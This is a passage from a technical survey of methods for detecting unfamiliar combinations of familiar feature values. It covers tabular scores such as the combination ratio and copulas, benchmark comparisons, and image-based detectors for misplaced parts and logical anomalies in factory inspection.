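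Wan and Wang also compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question. Following an order learned from other models' failures found about 80% of the vulnerable questions, starting with the strongest damage found 65–68%, and covering every pair of values found only 53–57%. The pair-covering designs needed only 25 tests because they treated the type and strength of image damage and of text damage as four separate features. Treating the image version and the text version as two features with 20 values each would require all 400 tests to cover every pair. Both sets of tests cover 100% of pairs by their own definitions of a feature, but the set of 25 misses more than 40% of the vulnerable questions.

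## Scoring how improbable a combination is

Coverage shows only whether a combination occurred in training, so ranking new inputs by how unfamiliar their combinations are requires a score. The probability of the whole input under a model of the training data is a poor score for this, because a single rare value can make an input improbable even if the rest of it is ordinary.

Suppose 10,000 records of shipping containers each list a port and a commodity. A new container comes from a port that appears in 2,000 records and carries a commodity that appears in 1,500, but the two appear together only twice. If port and commodity were unrelated, we would expect about 300 records with both. Another new container carries the same commodity from a port that appears only five times, never with that commodity. The expected count for this pair is 0.75, so its absence from the records is very weak evidence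 that the combination is unusual.

| | Port appears | Commodity appears | Together | Expected together | Probability of the pair | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common port | 2,000 | 1,500 | 2 | 300 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Rare port | 5 | 1,500 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.0001 | 1.1 |

The last two columns use the smoothed estimates explained below. The container from the rare port has the lower probability, so ranking by probability puts it first. Ranking by the combination ratio r puts the container from the common port first instead. The problem with ranking by probability gets worse with more attributes, since a record with ten attributes has ten chances to contain a rare value.

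When Das and Schneider wrote *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets* (2007), the standard approach was to fit a Bayesian network, which builds a joint distribution from each attribute's distribution given a few others, and flag records with low likelihood. They found that this approach often flags records just because they contain rare values, even though such records are not considered anomalies in some applications.

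### The combination ratio

Their alternative is to compute, for each record,

r(a, b) = P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)),

where a and b are the record's values on two sets of attributes that don't overlap. Each set can have up to k attributes. With k = 1 the method compares single attributes, such as port and commodity. With k = 2 it also compares, for instance, port and shipping line together against commodity. Ten attributes give 45 comparisons at k = 1 and 1,035 at k = 2.

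Comparing the larger sets can reveal dependences that pairs miss. In the even-parity data, where every training example has an even number of ones, all pairs have r = 1. (A, B) = (0, 0) occurs in a quarter of the examples and C = 1 in half, but they never occur together, so comparing {A, B} with {C} gives r = 0.

The probabilities have to come from counts, and raw counts would ruin the method. The rare port never appears with the commodity, so its unsmoothed ratio is 0, the most alarming value possible. Das and Schneider therefore use a smoothed estimate,

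P(a) = (C(a) + 1) / (N + 2),

where C(a) is the number of training records containing a and N is the total. For the common port, r = (3 × 10,002) / (2,001 × 1,501) ≈ 0.01. For the rare port, r = (1 × 10,002) / (6 × 1,501) ≈ 1.1, and there is no alarm.

Smoothing also sets a minimum count. If a and b never occur together in training, the ratio is

r = (N + 2) / ((C(a) + 1)(C(b) + 1)),

which is small only when both counts are large. With 10,000 records and an alarm at r ≤ 0.01, a value needs roughly 100 appearances before it can raise an alarm with any other value, and 666 before it can raise one with the commodity above. This is sensible protection against chance gaps. The price is that the check can't detect a real incompatibility between two moderately rare values until there is much more data.

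To save work, the method compares two attribute sets only if the mutual information between them exceeds a threshold. If two attributes are unrelated, a low ratio is probably due to chance, so the filter should reduce false alarms as well as computation. But it can also remove the combinations the method is meant to find. Suppose the records have only two yes-or-no attributes, whether a container came from the common port and whether it carried the commodity. The mutual information between them is about 0.05 bits, so a threshold of 0.1 bits would skip the pair, although the two values occur together 150 times less often than expected. The mutual information is low because it is an average over all records, and most records contain neither value. Anyone using such a filter should check which pairs it discards.

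Das and Schneider report that the ratio detects anomalies better than the likelihood approach does on real and semi-synthetic data, including shipping records. In semi-synthetic data the normal records are real and the anomalies are artificial, so the result depends on how the experimenter makes the anomalies. For example, swapping values between records produces the mismatches that the ratio measures. Das and Schneider also allow the training data to contain a few unlabelled anomalies. A single stray record would make a combination count as familiar under a check for complete absence, but it barely changes the ratio.

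On the Waterbirds images, the ratio for waterbirds on land is about 0.07 in the original training set and about 0.001 after removing the 56 images that show this pairing. An alarm that triggers below 0.01 would therefore miss the pairing in the original data, even though the pairing causes many errors there.

### Unexpected records and unexpected co-occurrences

Bertens, Vreeken and Siebes (2015), in *Beauty and Brains*, apply the same ratio to transactions, such as shopping baskets, where each record is a set of items. They distinguish two kinds of anomaly in a record. An unexpected transaction contains few of the patterns that are common in the rest of the data. An unexpected co-occurrence is a pair of patterns that are each frequent but appear together much less often than their frequencies imply. Their example is a population in which half the people drink Coke and half drink Pepsi, but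 almost nobody drinks both. Methods that look for missing or rare patterns would not flag someone who drinks both, because each habit is very common.

Their score for a transaction t is

score(t) = max [ −log₂ P(XY) + log₂ (P(X) P(Y)) ],

where the maximum is over all pairs of patterns X and Y contained in t. In other words, it is −log₂ r for the record's most surprising pair. If one person in a thousand drinks both colas, that person scores log₂(0.25/0.001), or about 8 bits. The score comes with its own explanation, because the pair that produced it is known.

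Das and Schneider had used the ratio eight years before Bertens and colleagues, who believed they were the first to address such anomalies. The way Bertens and colleagues choose patterns is newer. Comparing all frequent patterns takes too long, so they use an algorithm called SLIM to search for a small set of patterns that together compress the data well. These patterns can contain any number of items, which removes the limit k, but the method misses anomalies involving patterns outside the set. They score only records already in the dataset, so every pair has occurred at least once. A new record with a pair that never occurred would get an infinite score, so checking new inputs would again require smoothing.

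In their synthetic tests, they planted two patterns that each appeared in 20% of records but only once together. Their score ranked the planted record first in every setting. OC³, which scores a record by how poorly the common patterns compress it, ranked it on average 2,420th of 5,000 in one setting and 8,281st of 20,000 in another, close to what random ordering would give. COMPREX, a related method for categorical data, did no better. These are easy cases for the ratio, since two independent patterns this common would be expected to appear together in 200 of 5,000 records, and these appeared together in one. In a separate test of statistical power, detection was perfect only when the patterns were common enough, as expected from the minimum-count argument.

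The results are more mixed on real data than on synthetic data. In census records of 48,842 people, a woman listed as "husband" scored highest, followed by three men listed as "wife". OC³ ranked these four records 115th, 148th, 89th and 4,090th, so three were near the top there too. On a list of 101 animals, the platypus scored highest, as the only mammal there that lays eggs. The top conference abstract combined "pattern mining" with "training", which here meant physical exercise. The woman listed as a husband is probably a data-entry error, while the platypus is a correct record and the abstract uses a familiar word in another sense. The score can't separate these cases, so someone still has to look at the records.

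### How common values distort the ratio

The logarithm of r is called pointwise mutual information and has long been used in linguistics and drug safety. Researchers in those fields usually look for ratios far above 1, such as those for two words that keep appearing together. Williams (2023), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, warns that the measure depends on how common the values are as well as on how strongly they are associated.

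To separate these two things, he uses the odds ratio. If p₁₁ is the probability that both values occur, p₀₀ that neither does, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ that only one does, then

λ = p₀₀ p₁₁ / (p₀₁ p₁₀).

The odds ratio equals 1 when the values are independent, and it stays the same if either value becomes more common without a change in their association. Williams illustrates this with smallpox data from Sheffield, where 12% of people were unvaccinated. The pointwise mutual information between being unvaccinated and dying is 2.3 bits. Adjusting the table so that half the people are unvaccinated lowers it to 0.87 bits but leaves the odds ratio unchanged.

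The same distortion affects ratios below 1. Suppose two values avoid each other with an odds ratio of 1/16.

| How often each value occurs | Combination ratio r |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 |

An alarm at r = 0.1 would flag the last two cases but not the first, even though the avoidance is equally strong in all three. So a single threshold on r corresponds to different strengths of avoidance for different pairs of features.

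The odds ratio doesn't solve the problem of small counts. It is zero for every pair that never occurred, whether 300 joint appearances were expected or 0.75. Williams describes a remedy from the monitoring of drug side effects, where thousands of drug–reaction pairs have very few reports. The method assumes that most pairs have a ratio near 1, and moves an estimate away from that only as far as the count supports. When building a check, it also helps to show the observed and expected counts next to r, because "2 observed, 300 expected" is easier to judge than 0.01.

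### Continuous features

Exact measurements rarely repeat, so there are no joint counts to divide. One can sort the values into bins, with the losses described earlier, or estimate the copula density. The first step is to replace each value by its percentile, so that every feature becomes uniform between 0 and 1. The copula density c then describes how the percentiles go together, and the joint density is

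f(x₁, …, x_d) = c(u₁, …, u_d) × f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d),

where uᵢ is the percentile of xᵢ. Dividing both sides by the marginal densities shows that c is the continuous version of r.

For example, take two sensors whose readings follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are one standard deviation above average, c is about 3.7, so the pair is more likely than it would be if the sensors were independent. If one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below, c is about 0.0003. Neither reading in the second pair is unusual for its own sensor, since about a sixth of readings are at least that high and a sixth at least that low.

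That calculation assumed a known formula for the dependence. With many features no single standard formula is likely to fit, so statisticians build the copula from pairs. In such a construction, called a vine copula, three features give

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁ f₂ f₃ × c₁₂ × c₂₃ × c₁₃|₂,

where c₁₃|₂ describes the dependence between features 1 and 3 that remains once feature 2 is known. In general there are d(d − 1)/2 such pieces, so 50 features need 1,225. Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*, fit them with a search that keeps several candidate models at each stage, since an early mistake affects all the later pieces. The pieces then show which relationship an anomaly breaks. Their detector also uses labelled anomalies for calibration, which is a drawback if the combinations of interest have never occurred.

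Some vine models leave out most of the pieces. *Copula-based anomaly scoring and localization for large-scale, high-dimensional continuous data* (2019) cuts the vine off after its first level, because the number of parameters otherwise grows too fast. With 50 features, this keeps 49 direct pairs and no conditional ones. Even a full vine can miss some dependence, because in Pearson and colleagues' formula the strength of the link between features 1 and 3 is the same for every value of feature 2. If 1 and 3 rise together when 2 is high and move in opposite directions when 2 is low, the two effects largely cancel, much as they do in the even-parity data.

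Other density estimators perform worse when given irrelevant features, even if those features are pure noise. Freytsis, Perelstein and San (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Irrelevant Features*, added random features to simulated particle collisions. A density estimator built from decision trees, applied after a copula transformation, was less affected by these features than normalizing flows, which are neural networks that learn a density.

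A method with "copula" in its name doesn't necessarily measure dependence between features. *COPOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the theory above to introduce a widely used detector. The detector is meant to estimate the probability of an observation at least as extreme as the given one in every feature at once, but the derivation replaces this joint probability with a product of single-feature probabilities, which is correct only if the features are independent. The resulting score is the largest of three sums over the features. The first sums −log P(Xⱼ ≤ xⱼ), the second sums −log P(Xⱼ ≥ xⱼ), and the third uses one of these two terms for each feature, depending on the feature's skewness. The score uses the training data only through each feature's own distribution.

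In the earlier example, where A and B are always equal in training, the published COPOD algorithm gives the familiar combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) a score of 2 bits each and the unfamiliar combinations (0, 1) and (1, 0) a score of 1 bit each. It therefore ranks every unfamiliar combination as *less* anomalous than every familiar one, an AUROC of 0. Swapping the 0s and 1s in B changes the AUROC to 1. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of coding because COPOD does not learn which values go together.

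### Testing detectors on broken dependence

Real anomaly datasets mix many kinds of anomaly, so they can't show whether a detector detects unusual combinations in particular. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (Steinbuss and Böhm, 2020) proposes fitting a model to the normal records of a real dataset, then generating anomalies by changing one known property of the model. Its "dependency outliers" keep each attribute's distribution but not the relationships between attributes.

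Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) use this idea in a much larger comparison, *ADBench*. They fit a vine copula to the normal records, estimate each feature's distribution, and generate normal records from both. To generate dependency anomalies, they keep the single-feature distributions but replace the copula with one that makes all the features independent. They do this for 47 datasets, leaving out their ten image and text datasets partly because fitting a vine copula to so many features takes too much computation.

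Nearest-neighbour distance (KNN) did best on these anomalies among the 14 detectors that use no labels. It scores an input by its distance to its k-th closest training example. The local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours, came second. Steinbuss and Böhm had found a very local version of LOF best. Neither KNN nor LOF explicitly models the dependence between features, but both do well because of the geometry of the data. If two features are strongly related, the normal records lie close to a line or curve. Independent values mostly fall away from it, in places with no close neighbours.

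Most detectors trained on labelled anomalies did worse than KNN here. Han and colleagues suggest that the labelled anomalies don't represent the whole type. Independent values can break the normal relationships in many ways, and examples of some give a detector little help in recognizing the others.

Three of the detectors, COPOD, ECOD and the histogram-based HBOS, treat each feature independently, so in principle they have almost no information for detecting unfamiliar combinations. HBOS adds up one term per feature, and each feature has the same distribution in the normal and anomalous records, so the average score must be the same for both. Han and colleagues report the results on dependency anomalies as average ranks, and their appendix tables of AUROC cover the original benchmarks. Feature-independent methods can do very well on those benchmarks. On a breast cancer dataset, COPOD reached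 an AUROC of 0.997 and LOF only 0.406. But on a dataset of faults, KNN reached 0.730, ahead of HBOS at 0.513, COPOD at 0.439 and ECOD at 0.434. A high average on ordinary benchmarks may therefore reflect anomalies with extreme single values, so it is weak evidence that a detector can find unfamiliar combinations.

Some of the dependency anomalies are familiar combinations. If we make anomalies for the A and B example by drawing the two features independently, half of them land on (0, 0) or (1, 1) and are identical to normal records, so even a perfect detector has an AUROC of only 0.75. Steinbuss and Böhm compute ideal scores for their data partly to show how much error of this kind is unavoidable.

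The ADBench anomalies also break every relationship between features at once, which favours KNN. A squared distance is a sum over features, so many terms grow if all 50 features of a record stop matching each other. If only one pair is mismatched, at most two terms grow, and ordinary variation in the other 48 can hide them. The ADBench result is a good reason to include KNN as a baseline, but testing whether a method detects single mismatched pairs would require data with such pairs planted in it.

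### Predicting each feature from the others

Another way to use dependence is to predict each feature from the rest and look for large errors. It needs no explicit joint distribution, so it can borrow any good prediction method. What it measures is close to r but not the same. For two values,

P(a | b) = P(a) × r(a, b),

so a value can be improbable given the others either because the combination is odd or because the value is rare everywhere. A container from the rare port is hard to predict whatever it carries. To score the combination alone, one has to divide out P(a) again.

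Two detectors from 2026 follow this approach. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN, a network pre-trained on many synthetic tables that can predict a column of a new table from a few hundred example rows without further training. The detector first transforms the features into at most 100 new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, chosen so that they predict each other well on normal data. TabPFN then predicts each new feature from the others, using up to 500 normal records as examples. A small network estimates how large the error usually is for similar inputs, and the anomaly score is the average of the squared errors, each divided by its expected size. The same error therefore raises the score more in regions where predictions are usually accurate than in noisy ones.

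They tested it on all 57 ADBench datasets, training only on normal records. The table gives the average AUROC for their method, KNN and DTE-NP, which was the best of the other methods overall.

| Number of features | uLEAD-TabPFN | KNN | DTE-NP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 0.855 | 0.895 | 0.893 |
| 21 to 100 | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.790 |
| More than 100 | 0.740 | 0.706 | 0.719 |
| All datasets | 0.808 | 0.809 | 0.815 |

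uLEAD-TabPFN ranks first on datasets with more than 20 features, seventh on those with fewer, and third overall. This fits the point that distances become less informative as the number of features grows. The differences on individual datasets can be large. On satellite data about diseased trees, for example, uLEAD-TabPFN scored 0.975, while most other methods scored below 0.75. Its results across datasets also correlate less with those of the other methods than theirs do with each other, so it probably finds some anomalies that they miss. But the comparison used the original benchmark anomalies, not the ones with only the dependence removed, so it shows that checking dependence helps in general and doesn't measure how often the method would detect an unfamiliar combination of common values.

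Lu and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method in turn. On datasets with up to 100 features, average AUROC fell from 0.832 to 0.813 without the expected error sizes, to 0.785 with a simple decision tree in place of TabPFN, and to 0.720 without the transformation, when the method predicted the original features directly. The transformation makes it harder to identify the features involved in an alarm, because the detector checks relationships between weighted sums of features. One can trace an alarm back to the original features, but it will usually involve several of them.

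Methods that predict an average value can also miss anomalies. Suppose the normal values of two features lie on a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0). When one feature is 0, the other is 1 or −1 equally often, so its average is 0. The point (0, 0) therefore has no prediction error for either feature and is scored as perfectly normal, even though no training example lies there. KNN would flag it easily, which is one reason to run the two kinds of detector together.

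In *XION*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026) use much simpler predictions to look for attacks in network traffic. They learn from harmless traffic which features are still related once all the others are known. They then fit a linear model that predicts each feature from its related features, and divide each new prediction error by its usual size. The detector raises an alarm when the scaled errors of at least two features exceed a threshold. They compared it with Isolation Forest, a standard detector that scores a record by how few random splits separate it from the rest.

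| Dataset and attack | Attacks found, XION | Attacks found, Isolation Forest | False alarms, XION | False alarms, Isolation Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIC-IDS-2018** | | | 22% | 14% |
| Web request flood | 94% | 84% | | |
| Slowloris | 80% | 78% | | |
| SSH password guessing | 50% | 51% | | |
| **CIC-UNSW-NB15** | | | 17% | 10% |
| Denial of service | 99% | 71% | | |
| Exploits | 99% | 72% | | |
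| Reconnaissance | 100% | 39% | | |

XION's detection rate matches or exceeds Isolation Forest's except on password guessing, where it is one point lower, although Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani write that it is never lower. XION also raises more false alarms, so the detection rates alone don't show which method is better. On measures that cover all thresholds, XION is clearly better on CIC-UNSW-NB15, and the two methods differ little on CIC-IDS-2018. XION also processes new traffic in as little as a seventh of the time Isolation Forest takes.

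If the prediction errors followed a bell curve, each feature would cross the CIC-IDS-2018 threshold in about 1.2% of harmless traffic, so a false-alarm rate of 22% is surprisingly high even with many features. The rule of two violations probably gives less protection than it seems to, because an odd value in one feature also throws off the predictions for all its related features, so a single disturbance can easily count as two. This also makes the detection rates hard to interpret. A flood of requests pushes some features to extreme values, which produce large errors whether or not the combination is what makes the traffic unusual. Researchers could test how much of XION's success comes from combinations by shuffling single columns of harmless traffic, so that each feature keeps its usual values, and counting how many of the shuffled records raise an alarm.

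## Finding new arrangements of familiar parts in images

The detectors in the last section read their features from the columns of a table. An image has no columns, so a detector has to find the parts of a scene before it can check whether they belong together. Two common ways of scoring images skip this step, and both are poor at detecting new arrangements.

Patch-based detectors cut an image into small squares and compare each one with the most similar square in the training images. Suppose a picture shows a cup with its handle attached to the inside. Nearly every patch shows an ordinary piece of cup or handle and has a close match. Only the few patches where the two join look new. Patch-based detectors share a weakness with COPOD's sum over single columns, because neither method compares one part of the input with another. In *VID-AD*, Nakata, Zou and colleagues (2026) photographed ten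 small assembly scenes, such as bolts, washers and nuts sorted into bins. The objects are undamaged, but their number, length, type, position or pairing may be wrong. PatchCore, a widely used patch-based detector, had an average AUROC of 0.503 on these scenes when Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested it in *EviRef*.

Other detectors pool the whole image into one list of numbers. If pooling is a plain average over patches, swapping two patches doesn't change the result. Modern networks mix information between patches before pooling, so the result keeps some information about the arrangement, but small parts have little effect on it. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, a handle that covers six patches contributes about 3% of the average.

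### Scoring the parts and their arrangement

*Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents CoOD, a method that scores an object's parts and their arrangement separately. CoOD needs no training of its own. It relies on CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures to turn images and phrases into vectors, so that the vector for a picture of a cup is close to the vector for "a photo of a cup".

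A language model first lists the visible parts of each class, such as the body and handle of a cup. It is instructed to merge synonyms and leave out words for direction or position, which CLIP handles badly. CoOD then makes a heat map of where the object is, crops the image to that region and makes another heat map for each part. The parts and the background compete for each pixel. To describe the handle alone, CoOD blurs everything else and passes the image through CLIP again.

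The component shift score checks whether each part looks right:

CSS(x) = max over classes y of P(y | x) × (1/n) Σₚ P(p | xₚ).

Here n is the number of parts in class y, and xₚ is the image with everything except part p blurred. P(y | x) measures how well the whole image matches the class name, and P(p | xₚ) measures how well the isolated region matches the part name. A low score suggests an OOD image. If the familiar class is "basket", the score can detect that a bucket's body has the wrong texture, but not that a normal handle is in the wrong place, because it averages over parts that CLIP scores separately.

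The compositional consistency score is for misplaced parts. CoOD picks the four most typical patches of each part and compares them with reference images, a varied 1% sample of the training set. For each reference, it pairs the patches one to one so that partners look as alike as possible. It then fits a single affine map (a mix of shifting, rotating, scaling and shearing) that carries the positions in the test image onto the positions in the reference. CoOD keeps the reference with the smallest average leftover distance, d, and computes

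CCS(x) = max over classes of the average of exp(−d²) × similarity,

where the average is over the paired patches. A pair with similarity 0.9 contributes 0.9 if the map puts one patch exactly on top of the other, but only 0.33 if they end up one unit apart.

The affine map can account for a cup being tilted or further from the camera, but it can also fit some wrong arrangements. An affine map can carry any three points that aren't in a line onto any other three, so if an object has only three small parts, moving one of them may leave almost no error. The score works better when there are more parts, or when one part is large enough to determine the map by itself. Mirror reflections are affine too, so a table setting with the fork and spoon swapped could fit a correct one almost perfectly.

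The final score is CSS + α × CCS. Liu and colleagues use α = 0.5 for broad differences between classes and 0.2 for fine ones, such as between bird species. Nearby values give similar results.

Two tests measure whether detectors notice new arrangements of familiar parts. The first groups classes that share parts, such as unicycle, tricycle and mountain bike, from the image collection ImageNet. Each class in a group takes a turn as the familiar one, and the others count as out-of-distribution (OOD). For the second test, an image generator drew objects with one part in an impossible position, along with normal versions. The table gives the AUROC.

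| Detector | What it compares | Regrouped classes | Impossible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Whole image with class names | 0.688 | 0.545 |
| CoOD-F | Whole image with class and part names | 0.646 | 0.811 |
| CoOD | Located parts and their arrangement | 0.754 | 0.942 |

MCM, a standard detector based on CLIP's confidence, scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on impossible positions, as did most other existing detectors. CoOD-F, a faster version of CoOD without the consistency score, still achieves two thirds of the full method's gain over MCM on that test. Something besides the arrangement must therefore help distinguish these images. For example, a handle inside a cup is partly hidden, and the generator may draw strange objects in a slightly different style. Liu and colleagues removed pictures in which a part clearly looked different, but subtler differences could remain.

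CoOD adds both located parts and the consistency score to CoOD-F, so the results in the table don't separate their contributions. Liu and colleagues separate them in an ablation, though on ordinary OOD images and 54 ImageNet classes. Either score alone reached an AUROC of about 0.967 and accepted about 14% of OOD images when it accepted 95% of familiar ones. Together they reached 0.978 and accepted 9.7%, so the consistency score adds information. It seems to matter less for fine distinctions, such as those between bird species. There, adding a single part raised the AUROC from 0.754 to 0.958, and using four parts raised it only to 0.966. With one part there is hardly any arrangement to check, so most of that gain comes from how the part looks.

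CoOD has an AUROC of 0.942, but it still accepts 46% of the impossible objects when it accepts 95% of the normal ones. It processes 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM.

### Logical anomalies in factories

This problem also arises in factory inspection as logical anomalies, in which each part is sound but the number, position or combination of parts breaks a rule. Scratches and dents, by contrast, are structural anomalies. The standard benchmark, MVTec LOCO, comes from the machine-vision company MVTec and has 3,644 images of five products: breakfast boxes, juice bottles, pushpins, bags of screws and splicing connectors. Detectors train only on normal images. *Normality Prior Guided Multi-Semantic Fusion Network for Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows typical logical anomalies, including a breakfast box without almonds, compartments with too many pushpins and a bag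 with the wrong number of long and short screws.

Not all logical anomalies are unfamiliar combinations. If every compartment in the training images holds one pushpin, a compartment with two has a new value of a single feature, and counting pushpins would catch it. Cherry juice with an orange icon is an unfamiliar combination, because the juice and the icon are both common in training, but cherry, orange and banana juice each come with a matching fruit icon. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, point out that a classifier with one class for all normal bottles may learn each colour and each icon as normal separately. They clustered the normal images first and gave each cluster its own class. This raised the average AUROC over the five products from 0.929 to 0.949, and the entire gain came from the juice bottles and connectors,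 the two products that the clustering split.

*SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) checks the arrangement of parts on a composition map, a simplified copy of the image in which each pixel holds only the label of its part. To make these maps without manual labelling, SALAD sorts the features of a pretrained network into six clusters, takes precise outlines from a segmentation model, and labels each outline with the most common cluster inside it. A small network then learns to produce the maps directly from images, which removes many of the labelling mistakes.

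SALAD trains on wrong maps that it makes by damaging normal ones. It erases a part and fills the gap with a neighbouring label, copies in a part from another image, or covers an irregular area with a random label. One network learns to restore the original map, and a second learns to mark the damage by comparing the damaged map with the restored one. The composition score for a new image is the strongest mark the second network makes. SALAD adds this to an appearance score from an existing detector, EfficientAD, and to a global score that compares the average features of each part with their normal values.

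On logical anomalies, EfficientAD alone has an AUROC of 0.868. Adding either the composition score or the global score raises it to about 0.93, and using all three gives 0.965. Both improvements depend on finding the parts, since the global score also needs the map to average features part by part.

SALAD's AUROC on logical anomalies rose further, to 0.987, when it used better part maps from PSAD, a method that learns parts from a few hand-labelled images. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector without such part models and attributes most of its remaining gap on logical anomalies to their absence. The detector reached 0.772 on bags of screws, while PSAD reached 0.993. Segmentation errors can also be hard to notice. In an example from *SGDB* (2026), two objects merge into one region, and a clean-looking fragment gives a plausible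 but wrong length. Most newer methods still start from parts or objects. *ObjectCore* (2026), for example, matches objects one to one with those in the most similar normal image, much as CoOD matches patches.

### Changes in lighting and camera position

All the MVTec LOCO images were taken under controlled conditions. For each test image, Efe and Temizel chose at random whether to leave it unchanged, darken it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or zoom out by 5%, 10% or 15%. None of these changes affects whether the product is correct. The table gives the AUROC on logical anomalies for the original images, for the six altered conditions (scored separately, then averaged), and for the random mixture.

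| Method | Original | One condition at a time | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 0.977 | 0.750 | 0.681 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.856 | 0.623 |
| LogSAD | 0.892 | 0.775 | 0.739 |
| PatchCore | 0.754 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 0.932 | 0.928 | 0.925 |

CSAD, which compares local counts of part labels with those of normal images, was the best method on the original images but lost much of its accuracy even within a single condition. SALAD still ranked images fairly well within each condition. It failed mostly because dimming or zooming out raised the scores of normal products so much that no single threshold worked across conditions. A separate threshold for each lighting level could recover much of SALAD's loss but little of CSAD's.

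Efe and Temizel tested SALAD with the composition maps released for the original images, because the network that makes the maps isn't public. SALAD's composition score therefore had the same input in every condition, so the whole loss must come from the two appearance-based scores added to it. The test doesn't show whether dimmer light would degrade the maps themselves.

Efe and Temizel's own classifier learns to tell edited photographs from unedited ones, rather than measuring distance from normal images. A person describes the correct product, a language model turns the description into 20 types of rule violation, and an image editor applies them to normal photographs. The results are checked manually before training. The version in the table was trained without changes in brightness or zoom, so practice on the test conditions doesn't explain its stability. The evidence is still narrow,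 because the lighting and camera changes were simulated and the test didn't separately measure performance on real anomalies of types missing from the list.

VID-AD includes real changes of condition, as Nakata and colleagues photographed every scene on three backgrounds, in low light and out of focus. Huang and colleagues' detector, EviRef, labels the parts of each image and separately checks how much area each part covers, how pairs of parts are positioned relative to each other, and whether the whole image resembles the normal ones. Its AUROC averaged 0.921 and ranged from 0.916 to 0.930 across the five conditions. This stability depends partly on having 50 normal images from each condition. With normal images from only the white background, the average on the other four conditions fell from 0.919 to 0.860.

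Eight of the ten scenes had an average AUROC of at least 0.92. The two exceptions have rules about pairing. In Cookies (0.716), yellow cookies belong on the square dish and a black one on the round dish, and in Ropes (0.729), a rope's colour must match the word on its label. Two other scenes with rules about relations scored about 0.98, but their rules amount to fixed positions, such as orange balls in the top row and white balls in the bottom row. Pairings that can't be inferred from position are probably harder, and they are also the closest to an unfamiliar combination in the strict sense.

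EviRef's mistakes often start when it separates or labels the parts incorrectly. In one dim image, it merged neighbouring balls into a single region, so a misplaced ball no longer affected the measured positions, and the image scored as more normal than every normal image of that scene. In another, tomatoes and a potato had replaced the usual fruit, and EviRef labelled them as kiwis and oranges because it had no other labels, but the whole-image check still detected the anomaly.

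### Unseen pairs of attribute and object

*Multi-Attribute Open Set Recognition* (Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues, 2022) gave an earlier formulation for images with named attributes. Open-set recognition means classifying inputs from known classes while flagging those that belong to none of them. In the multi-attribute version, a network predicts each attribute separately, with a confidence score for each. Given an image of a red shirt, it should be able to flag the garment, the colour, or both as unknown. A new pairing of a known garment with a known colour counts as known, so the network is not supposed to flag unfamiliar combinations.

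Detection still gets worse when combinations are missing from training. Saranrittichai and colleagues tested whether networks trained on coloured handwritten digits could detect a digit shape absent from training. With a standard confidence score, the AUROC was 0.789 when training included every pairing of digit and colour. It fell to 0.574 with twice the minimum number of pairings, and to 0.486 when each digit had only one colour. In that last case, the confidence score for shape depended on colour alone, so a new shape in a familiar colour looked familiar.

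In *Seeing the Unseen*, Jing, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to detect unfamiliar pairs as a step toward naming them. Their method, COMO, has one classifier for whole pairs, such as "young cat", and another that recognises the attribute and the object separately. The pair classifier should be more useful for pairs it has trained on, and the separate one for new pairs, so it helps to know whether an image shows a new pair.

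COMO creates examples of unseen pairs for training. To represent "wet cat", it adds the attribute vector from a picture of wet ground to the object vector from a picture of a young cat. It trains the pair classifier to spread its prediction evenly over all the seen pairs when given such a vector. If no seen pair gets a raw score above a threshold on a test image, COMO treats the image's pair as unseen and changes the weights of the two classifiers. Jing and colleagues choose the threshold and weights using validation images that include real unseen pairs. Someone building a check may not have such images.

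The table gives results on UT-Zappos, a set of shoe photographs labelled by material and type. The metric is the area under a curve of accuracy on seen pairs plotted against accuracy on unseen pairs, multiplied by 100. It measures how well the model labels the shoes and is not the AUROC of a detector.

| Version | Area |
|---|---|
| No detection of unseen pairs | 41.9 |
| Detection without artificial outliers | 43.0 |
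| Outliers from ImageNet photographs | 42.6 |
| Outliers from an image generator | 42.8 |
| COMO | 43.7 |
| Given the true answer (seen or unseen) | 48.3 |

Knowing exactly which pairs are unseen would add 6.4 points. COMO gains 1.8 of those points, so its detection step is useful but leaves much room for improvement. Using photographs of unrelated objects as outliers gave slightly worse results than using no outliers, perhaps because a new pairing of shoe material and type looks very much like the familiar ones.

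### New arrangements and wrong ones

Normal examples alone can't show whether a new combination is a mistake. A shoe that COMO flags as an unseen pair has nothing wrong with it, but it can have the same combination ratio of zero in the training data as cherry juice with an orange icon, which is a mistake. CoOD's consistency score, which measures distance from familiar arrangements, has the same limit. EviRef gave a correct Cookies image a higher anomaly score than 86% of the anomalous images for that scene, only because someone had turned the tray by about 45 degrees.

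In a factory that makes one product in one layout, most new arrangements are faults, so treating them all as faults does little harm. That assumption fails for a model used on ordinary photographs. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, try only to name unseen pairs, not to flag them. For example, they estimate how pictures of sliced bread should look by adding the difference between sliced and fresh tomatoes to fresh bread. Their method reached 45.5 on the same UT-Zappos measure, though it also adapts CLIP's image encoder, which COMO leaves fixed.

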